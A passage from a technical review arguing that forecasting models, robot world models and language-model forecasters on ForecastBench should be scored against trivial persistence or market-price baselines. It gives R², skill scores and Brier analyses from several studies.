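The pattern extends beyond shares. Two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos, forecast 97 public benchmark data sets. Simple fitted models had a median R² of 0.56 on these data sets, compared with 0.0044 on hourly returns. Where the simple models' R² was at least 0.30, the foundation models' forecasts kept about three quarters of the target's amplitude. In the six cases where it was below 0.05, they kept less than 6%. This fits the theory, but a low R² for simple models cannot show that a series is unpredictable,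 because another model might predict it better.

### Accurate forecasts from the wrong part of the past

A model that copies its input relies on the latest value even when an earlier one carries the useful information. Foundation models also have trouble using earlier information. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tested whether models could use an event in one series, such as a spike, to forecast the response in another. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 forecast a response when it coincided with the event, but a weaker one than they should have. When the event was further back in the observed history, they forecast only a weak response, even though the event was still in the input. Three other models forecast little response at any delay.

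A model can also forecast well while using the wrong delay. In *Do Time-Series Forecasters Use the Right History*, Qian and Qian (2026) built artificial series in which each output equals a constant times the input from a fixed number of steps earlier, plus noise. They trained two networks, a TCN and N-HiTS, to forecast and, separately, to name the delay. They then tested whether the forecast depended on the named delay by zeroing the input at that delay and one step to either side. They counted the named history as unused if this changed the forecast no more than similar changes elsewhere in the input usually did.

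| Out of 1,200 cases | N-HiTS | TCN |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right delay | 600 | 873 |
| Forecast within 10% of the lowest possible error | 401 | 395 |
| Both | 177 | 248 |
| Both, but the named history was unused | 98 (55.4%) | 230 (92.7%) |

This is possible because evidence about the delay accumulates over a whole series, while forecast error is an average over its steps. For example, in a series of 10,000 steps, using the wrong delay might raise the squared error by only 2%. By Qian and Qian's formula, the best statistical method would then confuse the right and wrong delays about once in a trillion series, yet a forecaster that used the wrong one would still look nearly perfect.

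Some of the unused cases may be flat forecasts. If the input's contribution to the output has only 5% of the noise's variance, a network that ignores the input and always forecasts the average is within 5% of the lowest possible error. Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% hardly changed the proportions, at 55.3% for N-HiTS and 94.9% for the TCN, but with a weak enough signal a flat forecast would meet the 1% limit too.

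In a second task, each output also depended on the previous output, which made forecast error an even poorer guide to whether a model had identified the right delay. N-HiTS had a much lower forecast error than the TCN (0.540 against 0.935) but identified the wrong delay more often (in 57% of cases against 37%). A small network that also received past outputs had an error of 0.520 and identified the wrong delay in 78% of cases. A statistical method designed for the task had an error of 0.388 and identified the wrong delay in 12% of cases.

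Qian and Qian then rebuilt the networks so that the forecast could use only the input at the named delay. The distance between the named delay and the one that most affected the forecast fell from 9.8 steps to zero for N-HiTS and from 13.8 to zero for the TCN. Squared error also fell, by 10% for N-HiTS and 17% for the TCN. The named delay was correct about as often as before, so when it was wrong, the forecast now depended on the input at the wrong delay.

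## Robot world models compared with copying the last frame

A world model predicts what a robot will observe next if it takes a given action. A robot can plan with one by trying many sequences of actions in the model and carrying out the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. Most of the models in this section predict representations rather than pictures. A representation is a large set of numbers that one network, the encoder, computes from a camera image. A second network, the predictor, forecasts the next representation from the current one and the action.

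A robot arm moves a few pixels from one frame to the next, while the table and most of the objects on it stay where they are. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) predicts five frames ahead in most tasks because neighbouring images can be so similar. But even over five frames, copying the current representation is often an accurate forecast.

Surazhsky and colleagues first encountered this problem in their own navigation model. It explained 97.94% of the variance of its target, but copying the previous representation explained 99.62%, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying. They then compared copying with models released by other groups.

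### Four released models and a copier

DINO-WM uses an existing image encoder without changing it. The encoder divides each image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, called channels. Researchers at Meta trained a second version of DINO-WM and released it with their own model, JEPA-WM (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*). The fourth model, LeWM (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *LeWorldModel*), learns its own encoder and reduces each image to a single list of 192 numbers.

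The tests used three simulated tasks. In PointMaze, a ball must reach a target in a maze. In Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. In PushT, a pusher must move a T-shaped block into position. Surazhsky and colleagues tested LeWM only on PushT and the other three models on all three tasks.

The evaluation ran each model's released code on 1,024 short clips from that model's validation data. The prediction, the copy and the true next representation came from the same pass, so the model and the copy were scored against the same targets with the same formula. As a check, the copy was also scored as if it were a model, and its skill against persistence was exactly 0 in all 50 comparisons. The evaluation reproduced published results before using them for comparison. For example, it measured a picture error of 0.0067 for DINO-WM on PushT, against a published 0.007.

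Clips from the same episode resemble each other, so 1,024 clips contain less information than 1,024 independent samples. Surazhsky and colleagues therefore resampled whole episodes with replacement 10,000 times, recalculating the scores of the model and the copier each time, to get a 95% interval for the skill. On PushT, the interval for DINO-WM was 0.795 to 0.823 in one way of scoring, but intervals for that task are the least reliable because its validation data has only 21 episodes.

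### One set of predictions and several R² scores

R² compares the squared error with the spread of the targets around their average, and there is more than one way to average a representation with patches and channels. Permanent differences between patches count as spread if each channel has its own average, and permanent differences between channels count if each patch has its own. A model that copies the last frame gets these permanent differences exactly right, so they raise its R². A scorer can also average all the patches together before calculating any error, which removes the differences between patches and changes the errors themselves.

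The table gives DINO-WM's results on PushT. The model also predicts the robot's own state, such as its position, and the last row gives the scores for that prediction. The untrained predictor has the same design as DINO-WM's and uses the same trained encoder, but its weights are random.

| What is scored | Copier's R² | DINO-WM's R² | DINO-WM's skill | Untrained R² | Untrained skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
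| Image, patches averaged first | 0.351 | 0.829 | 0.74 | −12.5 | −19.7 |
| Image, an average for each channel | 0.854 | 0.972 | 0.81 | −0.25 | −7.5 |
| Image, an average for each patch | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.81 | 0.54 | −7.5 |
| Robot's own state | 0.756 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.30 | −1.9 |

Copying the last frame had an R² above 0.5 in 28 of the 38 settings, which covered all models, tasks and ways of scoring. In nine of the other ten, the scorer averaged the patches before scoring. On PointMaze, the R² of copying ranged from −0.33 to 0.98 depending only on how the image representation was scored.

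All four trained models beat copying the last frame on every measure of the image representation. LeWM had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.810 for copying.

The copier's score depends very little on which model is tested. DINO-WM, Meta's version of it and JEPA-WM use the same family of encoder. When R² was calculated with a separate average for each patch, their copiers' scores agreed to within 0.005 on each task. A developer with a fixed encoder can therefore calculate the copier's score before training a predictor.

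### Why the normalisation cancels in the skill score

Skill against persistence avoids the choice between averages, and the proof is short. Let A be the model's mean squared error, B the copier's, and S the spread of the targets around the chosen average. The model's R² is 1 − A/S and the copier's is 1 − B/S. Skill is the model's gain over the copier divided by the gain a perfect model would have:

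skill = [(1 − A/S) − (1 − B/S)] / [1 − (1 − B/S)] = (B − A)/B = 1 − A/B

S cancels, so the skill is the same whichever average the scorer uses. If the new scoring method also multiplies all squared errors by a constant, for example by averaging over a different number of rows, that constant cancels between A and B.

Suppose a representation has two channels, one that stays near 10 and one that stays near −10, and each varies around its own average with a variance of 1. The spread is 1 when measured around each channel's own average and 101 when measured around their shared average of 0.

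| Forecast | Squared error | R², separate averages | R², shared average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Copy of the latest value | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Always 10 and −10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.990 | −4 |

With a shared average, a forecast that never changes has an R² of 0.99. No fixed R² threshold works for both columns.

The proof does not cover averaging the patches first, because that changes A and B by different factors. This is why DINO-WM's skill on PushT is 0.74 in one row of the earlier table and 0.81 in the next two. A researcher still has to decide which errors matter.

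### An untrained network that passes a fixed threshold

The untrained DINO-WM predictors had an R² of 0.53 to 0.54 on the three tasks when the scorer used an average for each patch, so they would pass a threshold of 0.5. Their squared errors were 8.5 to 29 times those from copying the last frame, so they were not copying their input, even though they have residual connections from input to output.

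These untrained networks score well for the same reason as the constant forecast in the two-channel example. Surazhsky and colleagues calculated that always forecasting each channel's average value would give an R² of 0.60 to 0.71 here, higher than the untrained networks' scores. Roughly preserving the permanent differences between channels raises a network's R², even if everything else in its output is wrong. The direct path from input to output can preserve these differences. JEPA-WM's untrained predictor has randomly initialised layers between its input and output, and its R² was slightly below zero.

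The copier therefore controls for what a model can gain from slow change in the data, and the untrained network controls for what comes from the network's design and the scoring rule.

### A copier row in a published table

Zhou and colleagues also turned DINO-WM's predictions back into pictures and compared these, along with pictures from four rival methods, with the true next frame. Three of the rivals, R3M, ResNet and DINO CLS, are versions of the same world model with different encoders, each of which summarises an image in a single list of numbers. The fourth, AVDC, generates images directly. The comparison used LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two pictures look (lower is better), and SSIM, which measures similarity of structure (higher is better).

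Surazhsky and colleagues found that the published scores come from a test in the released code that predicts one step ahead from true past frames. They scored the previous frame as a prediction in the same way and added the result to the table. The last column below, from Zhou and colleagues, gives the share of PushT trials in which a robot planning with the model reached the goal.

| Method | PushT, LPIPS | PushT, SSIM | Wall, LPIPS | PushT, planning success |
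|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.007 | 0.985 | 0.0016 | 90% |
| Copy of the previous frame | 0.035 | 0.965 | 0.0236 | n/a |
| DINO CLS | 0.039 | 0.973 | 0.004 | 44% |
| R3M | 0.045 | 0.956 | 0.008 | 42% |
| AVDC | 0.046 | 0.959 | 0.030 | n/a |
| ResNet | 0.063 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 20% |

On PushT, all four models compared with DINO-WM had a worse LPIPS than the copied frame, though DINO CLS had a better SSIM. On Wall, only AVDC scored worse than the copy. DINO-WM scored better than the copy on every measure, so it still ranks first.

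The result for DINO CLS is fragile because it lost to the copy by only 0.004. Each published score comes from a single batch of clips, and Zhou and colleagues give two values, 0.007 and 0.005, for DINO-WM's LPIPS on PushT with the full training data. Surazhsky and colleagues also had not predicted that any rival would do worse than the copy, and noticed it only after measuring the copy to compare it with DINO-WM.

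A rival to DINO-WM can also score worse than the copied frame because its decoder produces poor images. The copied frame is a real image, while each method's prediction has to pass through a decoder that turns numbers into pixels. DINO-WM's decoder adds little error, with an LPIPS of 0.0045 when it decodes the true next representation, but nobody has published this figure for the rivals.

The planning results suggest that the rival models had learned more than copying. A copier would predict the same future for every sequence of actions, so a planner using it could not choose between them. Planning with DINO CLS and R3M, however, brought the robot to its goal in more than 40% of trials. Comparison with a copied frame tests the predicted picture, and a model can fail that test while still predicting how different actions lead to different outcomes. However, a DINO-WM trained on only 200 recorded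 trajectories did worse than the copy on both measures (0.056 and 0.949), and planning with it succeeded in only 8% of trials.

All these tests used one-step forecasts. Copying the last frame becomes less accurate as lead time grows, so the competing models might beat it over longer forecasts, which Surazhsky and colleagues did not test.

### Trained models that lose to copying

On Wall, the released model JEPA-WM forecast the representation of the robot's own state with a high R² of 0.9557, but copying the previous representation did better, at 0.9791. The model's skill was −1.12 (interval −1.47 to −0.83), so its squared error was about twice that of copying. The agent moves so little in five frames that copying leaves only about 2% of the variance unexplained.

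This finding is provisional because Surazhsky and colleagues do not rule out a fault in how their test handles Meta's models on Wall. Meta's version of DINO-WM did even worse on the same measure, with an R² of −0.51, while the original DINO-WM beat copying the last frame, with a skill of 0.82. An untrained copy of Meta's version had an R² of about −689,000, which the researchers could not explain. In the other two tasks, both Meta models had skills of at least 0.97 on this measure.

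The navigation model that started the study provides more examples, although its code is not public. In 18 of 197 measurements, its R² was above 0.5 even though its error was larger than that of copying. Two versions of the model differed only in how many pieces the encoder split each observation into. With one piece, the model had an R² of 0.87 and copying had 0.28. With four pieces, the model had 0.94 and copying had 0.99. The four-piece version had the higher R², but its skill relative to copying was −4.45, compared with 0.82 for the one-piece version.

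### Why safeguards against collapse allow copying

When the encoder and predictor learn together, they can eliminate the prediction error by giving every image the same representation, which makes the model useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a penalty that pushes the representations of different images towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, so that they can't all be equal. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to work out the robot's action from the difference between two successive representations, which is impossible if the two are the same.

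Both safeguards apply only to the encoder's representations of real images, not to the predictor's output. As Surazhsky and colleagues point out, a predictor that returns its input unchanged fully satisfies them. Only the prediction error penalizes such a predictor, and that error is small when successive representations are close.

Delta-JEPA's safeguard increases the error from copying by forcing successive representations apart. But a related effect can inflate skill against persistence. Surazhsky and colleagues describe an encoder that adds a step counter or a copy of the action to the representation. Such a signal changes quickly but is trivial to predict, so the error from copying rises while the model's does not, and skill goes up even though the model has learned nothing about how objects move. When the encoder is also trained, skill therefore needs support from other evidence, such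 as planning results. In planning, Delta-JEPA succeeded at moving a cube 79% of the time, against 64% for LeWM.

An encoder can also adapt so that copying becomes correct. Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, describe a representation as a static part, such as the background, plus a moving part multiplied by a weight α. The static part does not change between frames, so:

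copier's error = α² × mean squared change in the moving part

Halving α cuts the error of copying to a quarter, and at α = 0 the error is zero. The safeguard of Maes and colleagues does not prevent this, because the static parts of different scenes can still follow the required distribution. Skill against persistence does not reveal it either. If a model predicts a fixed fraction of the movement, its error also shrinks with α², so the ratio of the two errors stays the same, while its R² rises towards 1 as the movement disappears from the representation.

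Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how much of the representation's variance came from change over time within a clip. That share shrank quickly during training, even with the standard safeguard of computing prediction targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In response, they gave errors in the changing part of a forecast twice the weight of errors in its average, and left nearly static patches out of the training objective. Success on altered versions of the robot's tasks rose from 30.4% to 36.9%.

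Models that predict computer screens can also copy their input. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) calls this the "identity shortcut". The models it tested, which generate the next screen as an image or web page, often produced something close to the current screen even when an action changed most of it.

### Switching the predictor off

A more direct test compares a model's performance with and without its predictor. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) did this with videos of people doing household tasks. Each model was given a few seconds of video and had to pick the true continuation from eleven clips of the same video, so chance was 9.1%. The model picked the clip closest to its forecast when the predictor was on, and the clip closest to its input when the predictor was off.

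The table gives the share of correct choices when the continuation was one or four seconds long. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 are video models from Meta.

| Model | 1 s, predictor on | 1 s, predictor off | 4 s, predictor on | 4 s, predictor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 82.4% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 30.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 (smaller version) | 45.2% | 50.0% | 36.1% | 25.8% |
| DINO-WM | 14.4% | 34.2% | 12.6% | 29.4% |

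Over all 27,000 trials, the V-JEPA 2.1 predictor raised accuracy from 44.4% to 73.6%, a skill of 0.52 by the general formula. The smaller V-JEPA 2 reached 42.4%, more than four times chance, but its encoder alone reached 39.6%. Its predictor's skill was therefore only 0.05, and at one second the predictor lowered accuracy.

DINO-WM's low scores are not a fair measure of its predictor. DINO-WM takes the robot's actions as input, but the household videos don't include any, so Maheshwari supplied zeros. The comparison still shows that beating chance is a weak standard, because DINO-WM beat chance even though its predictor made the choices worse.

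Maheshwari also calculated uncertainty by resampling whole videos. The resulting intervals were up to 2.1 times as wide as those calculated by treating each trial as independent, so a simple count of trials can exaggerate precision.

### How often papers report a trivial baseline

Surazhsky and colleagues checked 20 recent papers on world models for a trivial baseline, such as copying the last frame or always predicting the same thing. Six papers didn't measure prediction quality, and most of those judged their models by success at tasks. Of the 14 that did, 11 reported no trivial baseline, two mentioned that their scores were hard to interpret but didn't measure a baseline, and one measured a baseline. The 11 include the papers that introduced DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM.

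The exception is *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts the force on a robot's wrist 0.4 seconds ahead in tasks the model had not seen. Persistence had an R² of 0.31 and the model 0.47, a skill of 0.23. An untrained network reached 0.38 with only a simple linear formula fitted to its internal state, so nearly half of the model's advantage over persistence was available without training the network.

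The survey covered only the papers' text and appendices, so it could have missed baselines in their code. It found that such baselines are rare, which does not establish that any paper's conclusion is wrong. Two 2026 papers outside the survey do include such a baseline. *ThinkJEPA* repeats the last observed representation as a sanity check in a robot-pushing test. *Gaze World Model* compares its predictor with both the last observation and the average of the observations so far. The average was the stronger baseline, and the predictor's error was 3.5% lower than the average's over the whole image and 5.8% lower in the parts that moved most.

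## Language models that are shown the market price

ForecastBench, a public test of how well language models predict real events, has a copying baseline built into its scoring formula, although its leaderboard does not show the baseline. The baseline copies the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 36% chance of happening.

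### ForecastBench and the Brier score

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, which asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions taken from four forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions generated from time series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year than today.

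The institute keeps two main leaderboards. On the Baseline board, models work without tools or market prices. On the Tournament board, developers may add any tools, and the prompt for each market question includes the price, usually from ten days before the forecast is due.

Most dataset questions ask about change, so the latest value does not answer them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that every method was at chance on questions about share prices. (This is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the meteorologist who wrote about reference forecasts in 1992.) Assuming no change does work for some dataset questions, such as whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, where the answer was yes 99% of the time.

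The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. Here are four invented questions:

| Question | Price | Model's forecast | Outcome | Price's squared error | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
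| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The price has a Brier score of 0.103 and the model 0.073. Since the Brier score is a squared error, skill against the price can be calculated in the same way as skill against persistence, and here it is 0.30. All of the gain came from the third question, and the model did slightly worse than the price on the first two.

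The leaderboard converts these numbers into the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. The Forecasting Research Institute proposed the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. In the example, the price scores 67.9 and the model scores 73.1.

Repeating the market price is equivalent to a persistence forecast, since today's price, like a share price, should be close to the best forecast of tomorrow's. But while persistence has a low error when a series changes slowly, a copied price has a low error when traders are well informed and the events are fairly predictable.

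### What repeating the price scores

On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from each forecaster's, so that a forecaster who got hard questions is not at a disadvantage. A forecaster who repeated the price exactly would therefore get an adjusted score of zero. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, calculates where that zero falls on the published index.

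Zero skill could mean matching either of two prices, because the formula uses the price on the day the forecast is due, while the prompt contains an older one. Over the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. The table shows results as of 11 August 2026, with skill calculated from the adjusted scores.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Squared error behind the index | Skill against the price shown |
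|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, the best AI system | 76.6 | 0.055 | 0.35 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 | 0.060 | 0.29 |
| Price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 | 0.09 |
| Price shown in the prompt | 70.9 | 0.085 | 0 |

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their skill in the table is approximate, because the adjustment preserves differences between squared errors but not their ratios. On the 57 resolved questions they answered, their Brier score was 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the price on the due date, which gives a skill of 0.17. The adjusted figures imply 0.22 for the same comparison.

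Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than the price shown in the prompt. The other 69 scored better, some probably by luck. To account for luck, Dominus took the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions and resampled each one's questions 2,000 times. In this test, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

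The article describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the adjusted scores it resamples use the price on the due date, which none of them had in the prompt. The due-date price is a stricter reference by about 0.008, so a model that copied its prompt perfectly would be expected to lose by that amount, and over enough questions it could end up among the 442. The count therefore does not show that 442 forecasters would have done better by copying.

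Two forecasters beat the due-date price before the correction. Cassi's squared error was lower by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Both margins would probably be about 0.008 larger against the older price. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as its human reference, but weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it already ranked first on much of the same data. With hundreds of entries, some will lead by chance, as a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also pointed out.

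Murphy scored the supplied price as a forecast on 200 market questions from October and November 2025. He compared it with his system, BLF, which searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence, and with three other systems. All four received the price.

| Forecast | Questions | Brier Index | Difference from the price on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 200 | 83.8 | +2.3 |
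| Cassi | 200 | 82.0 | +0.5 |
| Price alone | 200 | 81.5 | 0 |
| Foresight-32B | 100 | 81.0 | −0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 79.5 | −1.9 |

BLF's lead corresponds to a skill of 0.23 against the price, but it was not statistically significant. The lead came entirely from the November questions, where BLF was 5.1 points ahead, and on the October questions it was 0.1 points behind. BLF significantly beat a simple baseline on the whole benchmark, but this was due to the dataset questions. Without the running summary, the same search system had an index between 78.9 and 80.4 with three different language models, which is worse than the price it was given in its prompt.

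The price scores 81.5 here and 70.9 in Dominus's analysis because Murphy's questions were easier to predict. Like R², the index depends heavily on the data. It also changes over time. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, but their published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the benchmark's pool of resolved questions had become harder. The index for copying the due-date price fell from 76.3 to 72.3 over the same period.

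### A correlation of 0.994

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led the language models on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices in the prompt. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 equalled the price exactly, and the median difference from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the price. They also noted that this was a poor way to copy, since a model could look up the current price instead of using one from ten days earlier.

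Correlation with the market price does not by itself prove that a model copied it. A good market price is close to the best estimate that public information allows, so an independent forecaster with the same information should arrive at nearly the same number, just as an ideal forecaster of a random walk gives the same forecasts as one that copies the last value. The human forecasts are not independent of the price either, because the superforecasters saw it on every market question. One wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right".

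Correlation is also an insensitive measure of closeness when the prices are spread widely between 0 and 1. If the prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points and a forecaster departs from each by a typical 4 points in random directions, the correlation is 0.35/√(0.35² + 0.04²), or 0.994. In the four-question example, the model's correlation with the price is 0.98 although its skill against the price is 0.30, because one useful departure is enough for a high skill and hardly lowers the correlation.

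The exact matches and the median difference are much better evidence of copying. Matches in the middle of the range are stronger evidence than matches near 0 or 100%, because an independent forecaster might well say 1% when the price is 1% but would rarely reproduce a price of 37.4%. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%.

A forecast close to the market price does not show where the number came from. Dominus found that some anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard were within half a point of the market price on 41 to 67% of questions. Their developers do not publish their prompts, so these systems may have used the supplied price or looked up a live one. Questions whose price moved a lot in the ten days would help separate these cases. A forecast that stayed at the old price must have come from the prompt or from outdated information,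 while one that matched the new price could have been copied from the live market or reached by reading the news well.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi had become the first named system to rank above them on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like forecasting skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. The data were consistent with Cassi and the superforecasters being equally accurate (p = 0.41).

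That test uses the superforecasters as the reference and does not measure whether either side improved on the market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. It also complained that the new announcement did not mention the correlation of 0.994, and argued that whether the top systems forecast independently or repackaged market prices was still unexplored.

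The institute does not appear to have answered the copying point in public. It had already acknowledged in its announcement that the human baseline was old, and promised a new superforecaster round for the autumn. It also answered questions from Dominus about the scoring, and said that the market price was the right reference for systems with tools. The adjusted score partly addresses Good Judgment's point, since copying the price in the prompt would give an index of 70.9 and Cassi scored 76.6. Cassi must have done something other than repeat the old price, although part of its lead could come from looking up newer ones. The price on the due date scored 72.3.

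Good Judgment also described a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did only as well as the market. According to its written reasons for the April 2026 forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet tell where the market was wrong. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's briefly fell below 90%.

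The AI's stated reasons are better evidence of copying than its accuracy is, because an independent forecaster as good as the market would also have tied with it. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. The September example also makes very little difference in squared error, since a forecast of 92% for an event that happens has an error of 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% has an error of 0. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports a stronger record for the superforecasters. It summarises an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found them 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's rate decisions in 2024 and 2025.

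### Withholding the price

The most direct check is to remove the price from the prompt and see how much accuracy the model loses. ForecastBench does this with its own baseline models, which answer the same questions with and without the price. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Of 30 runs, 29 scored higher with the price, but the median run with the price still scored below the 70.9 that comes from copying it.

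Showing models the market price can also hide their progress, because a model that copies the price gains little from being a better forecaster. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when the models received the price and by 0.036 a year when they did not.

These baseline models could not search the web. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system with web search on the 76 market questions in an early ForecastBench round. The system combines forecasts from several search agents. The researchers blocked the main prediction-market websites so that it could see a price only when they supplied it.

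| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no price | 0.116 | −0.21 |
| Model alone, with price | 0.103 | −0.07 |
| Price alone | 0.096 | 0 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 | 0.11 |
| Model with search, with price | 0.075 | 0.22 |

When the model was given the market price but could not search, its forecasts were less accurate than the price. With search, it beat the price without being shown it, so it cannot have been copying that price. News articles may still quote market odds, and because the questions were already resolved, some search results may have revealed the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% did, and found that these results made almost no difference to the scores. A live test on 64 markets that closed in August 2025 avoided the problem of leaked outcomes. The system scored 0.100 without the price and the market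 scored 0.111, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few questions.

They also scored forecasts for 1,750 markets that were still open, using the market price in place of the outcome. The system's error was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. Such a score can show that search brings forecasts closer to the market, but a model that copied the price would have an error of 0.

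Without seeing market prices, AI systems now forecast almost as well as professionals. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between bots and professionals, and its spring 2025 questions came without a market or crowd forecast to copy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the best ten bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question on the tournament's scale in that season and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that is not statistically significant. The near-chance score of ForecastBench's baseline models is therefore a poor guide to what current systems with tools can do.

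Withholding the price measures how well a system forecasts by itself, but not how much it adds for someone who already has the price. A system could forecast well using only news that traders had already taken into account, without improving on the market's forecast.

### Regressing outcomes on the price and the forecast

Alur and colleagues measured what the forecast adds by finding the blend of forecast and price that best predicts the outcomes:

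blend = price + w × (forecast − price)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the price gets the remaining 1 − w. Ignoring those limits, the weight that minimises the blend's squared error is:

w = mean of (outcome − price)(forecast − price) / mean of (forecast − price)²

The numerator is positive if events tended to turn out on the side of the price towards which the forecast had moved. A w of 0 means that the departures from the price carried no information, and a w of 1 means that a user should adopt them in full. Expanding the squares gives two further results, in which D is the mean squared departure:

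forecast's error − price's error = (1 − 2w) × D

price's error − blend's error = w² × D

A forecast therefore beats the price by itself only if w is above one half, but it improves the blend whenever w is above zero. Alur and colleagues found a forecaster that did worse than the market but still improved the blend on MarketLiquid, a set of 1,610 questions from actively traded markets.

| Questions | Price's Brier score | AIA Forecaster's Brier score | Weight on the forecast (95% interval) | Weight on the price | Blend's Brier score |
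|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 76 market questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) | 0.14 | 0.079 |
| MarketLiquid, 1,610 questions | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.67 | 0.106 |

The formulas also show how far the forecasts were from the price. On MarketLiquid the forecast's error was 0.0152 higher than the price's, so D is 0.0152/0.34, or 0.045, and a typical departure was 21 percentage points. The implied error of the blend is 0.1057, which agrees with the published 0.106. A forecaster this far from the market is not copying it, though its correlation with the price would still be about 0.86 if its departures were random and prices were spread as in the earlier example. Keeping a third of each departure improved on the price, giving the blend a skill of about 0.04 against it.

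The interval for that weight may be too narrow. The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each with forecasts at five dates, so they contain less information than 1,610 separate events.

The weights on ForecastBench are harder to interpret because the price had probably already influenced the forecasts. The forecaster's error of 0.075 is the same as that of the run that received the price. Alur and colleagues concluded that the price added nothing to their forecasts there, but if the forecasts already reflected the price, its low weight shows that the system had used it well, not that the system could have done without it. To measure how much independent information the price and the forecast each contain, the regression needs forecasts that a model made without seeing the price.

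The weight w is unstable when a model nearly copies the market price. Its departures from the price are tiny, so the numerator and denominator of w are both close to zero, and a few outcomes can move w anywhere between 0 and 1. GPT-4.5's median departure is half a point, so the size of D would be more informative than w. Skill against persistence is unstable for a similar reason when a series barely changes.

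### Scoring only the departures from the price

A simpler check subtracts the forecast's squared error from the price's squared error on each question. The difference is zero when the forecast equals the price, so a model can gain or lose only where its forecast differs. ForecastBench's adjustment already does this with the due-date price. Dominus recommends drawing the score of a model that copies the price as a horizontal line on the leaderboard.

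On many questions, a forecaster can gain little over the market price. If the price is 3% and the event does not happen, the price's squared error is 0.0009, and even a perfect forecaster can gain no more than that. Half of the prices are about this close to certainty, so the average gain depends largely on the other half. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Two equally skilled forecasters can therefore have different average gains if they answer different mixes of questions. However, the mix made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result.

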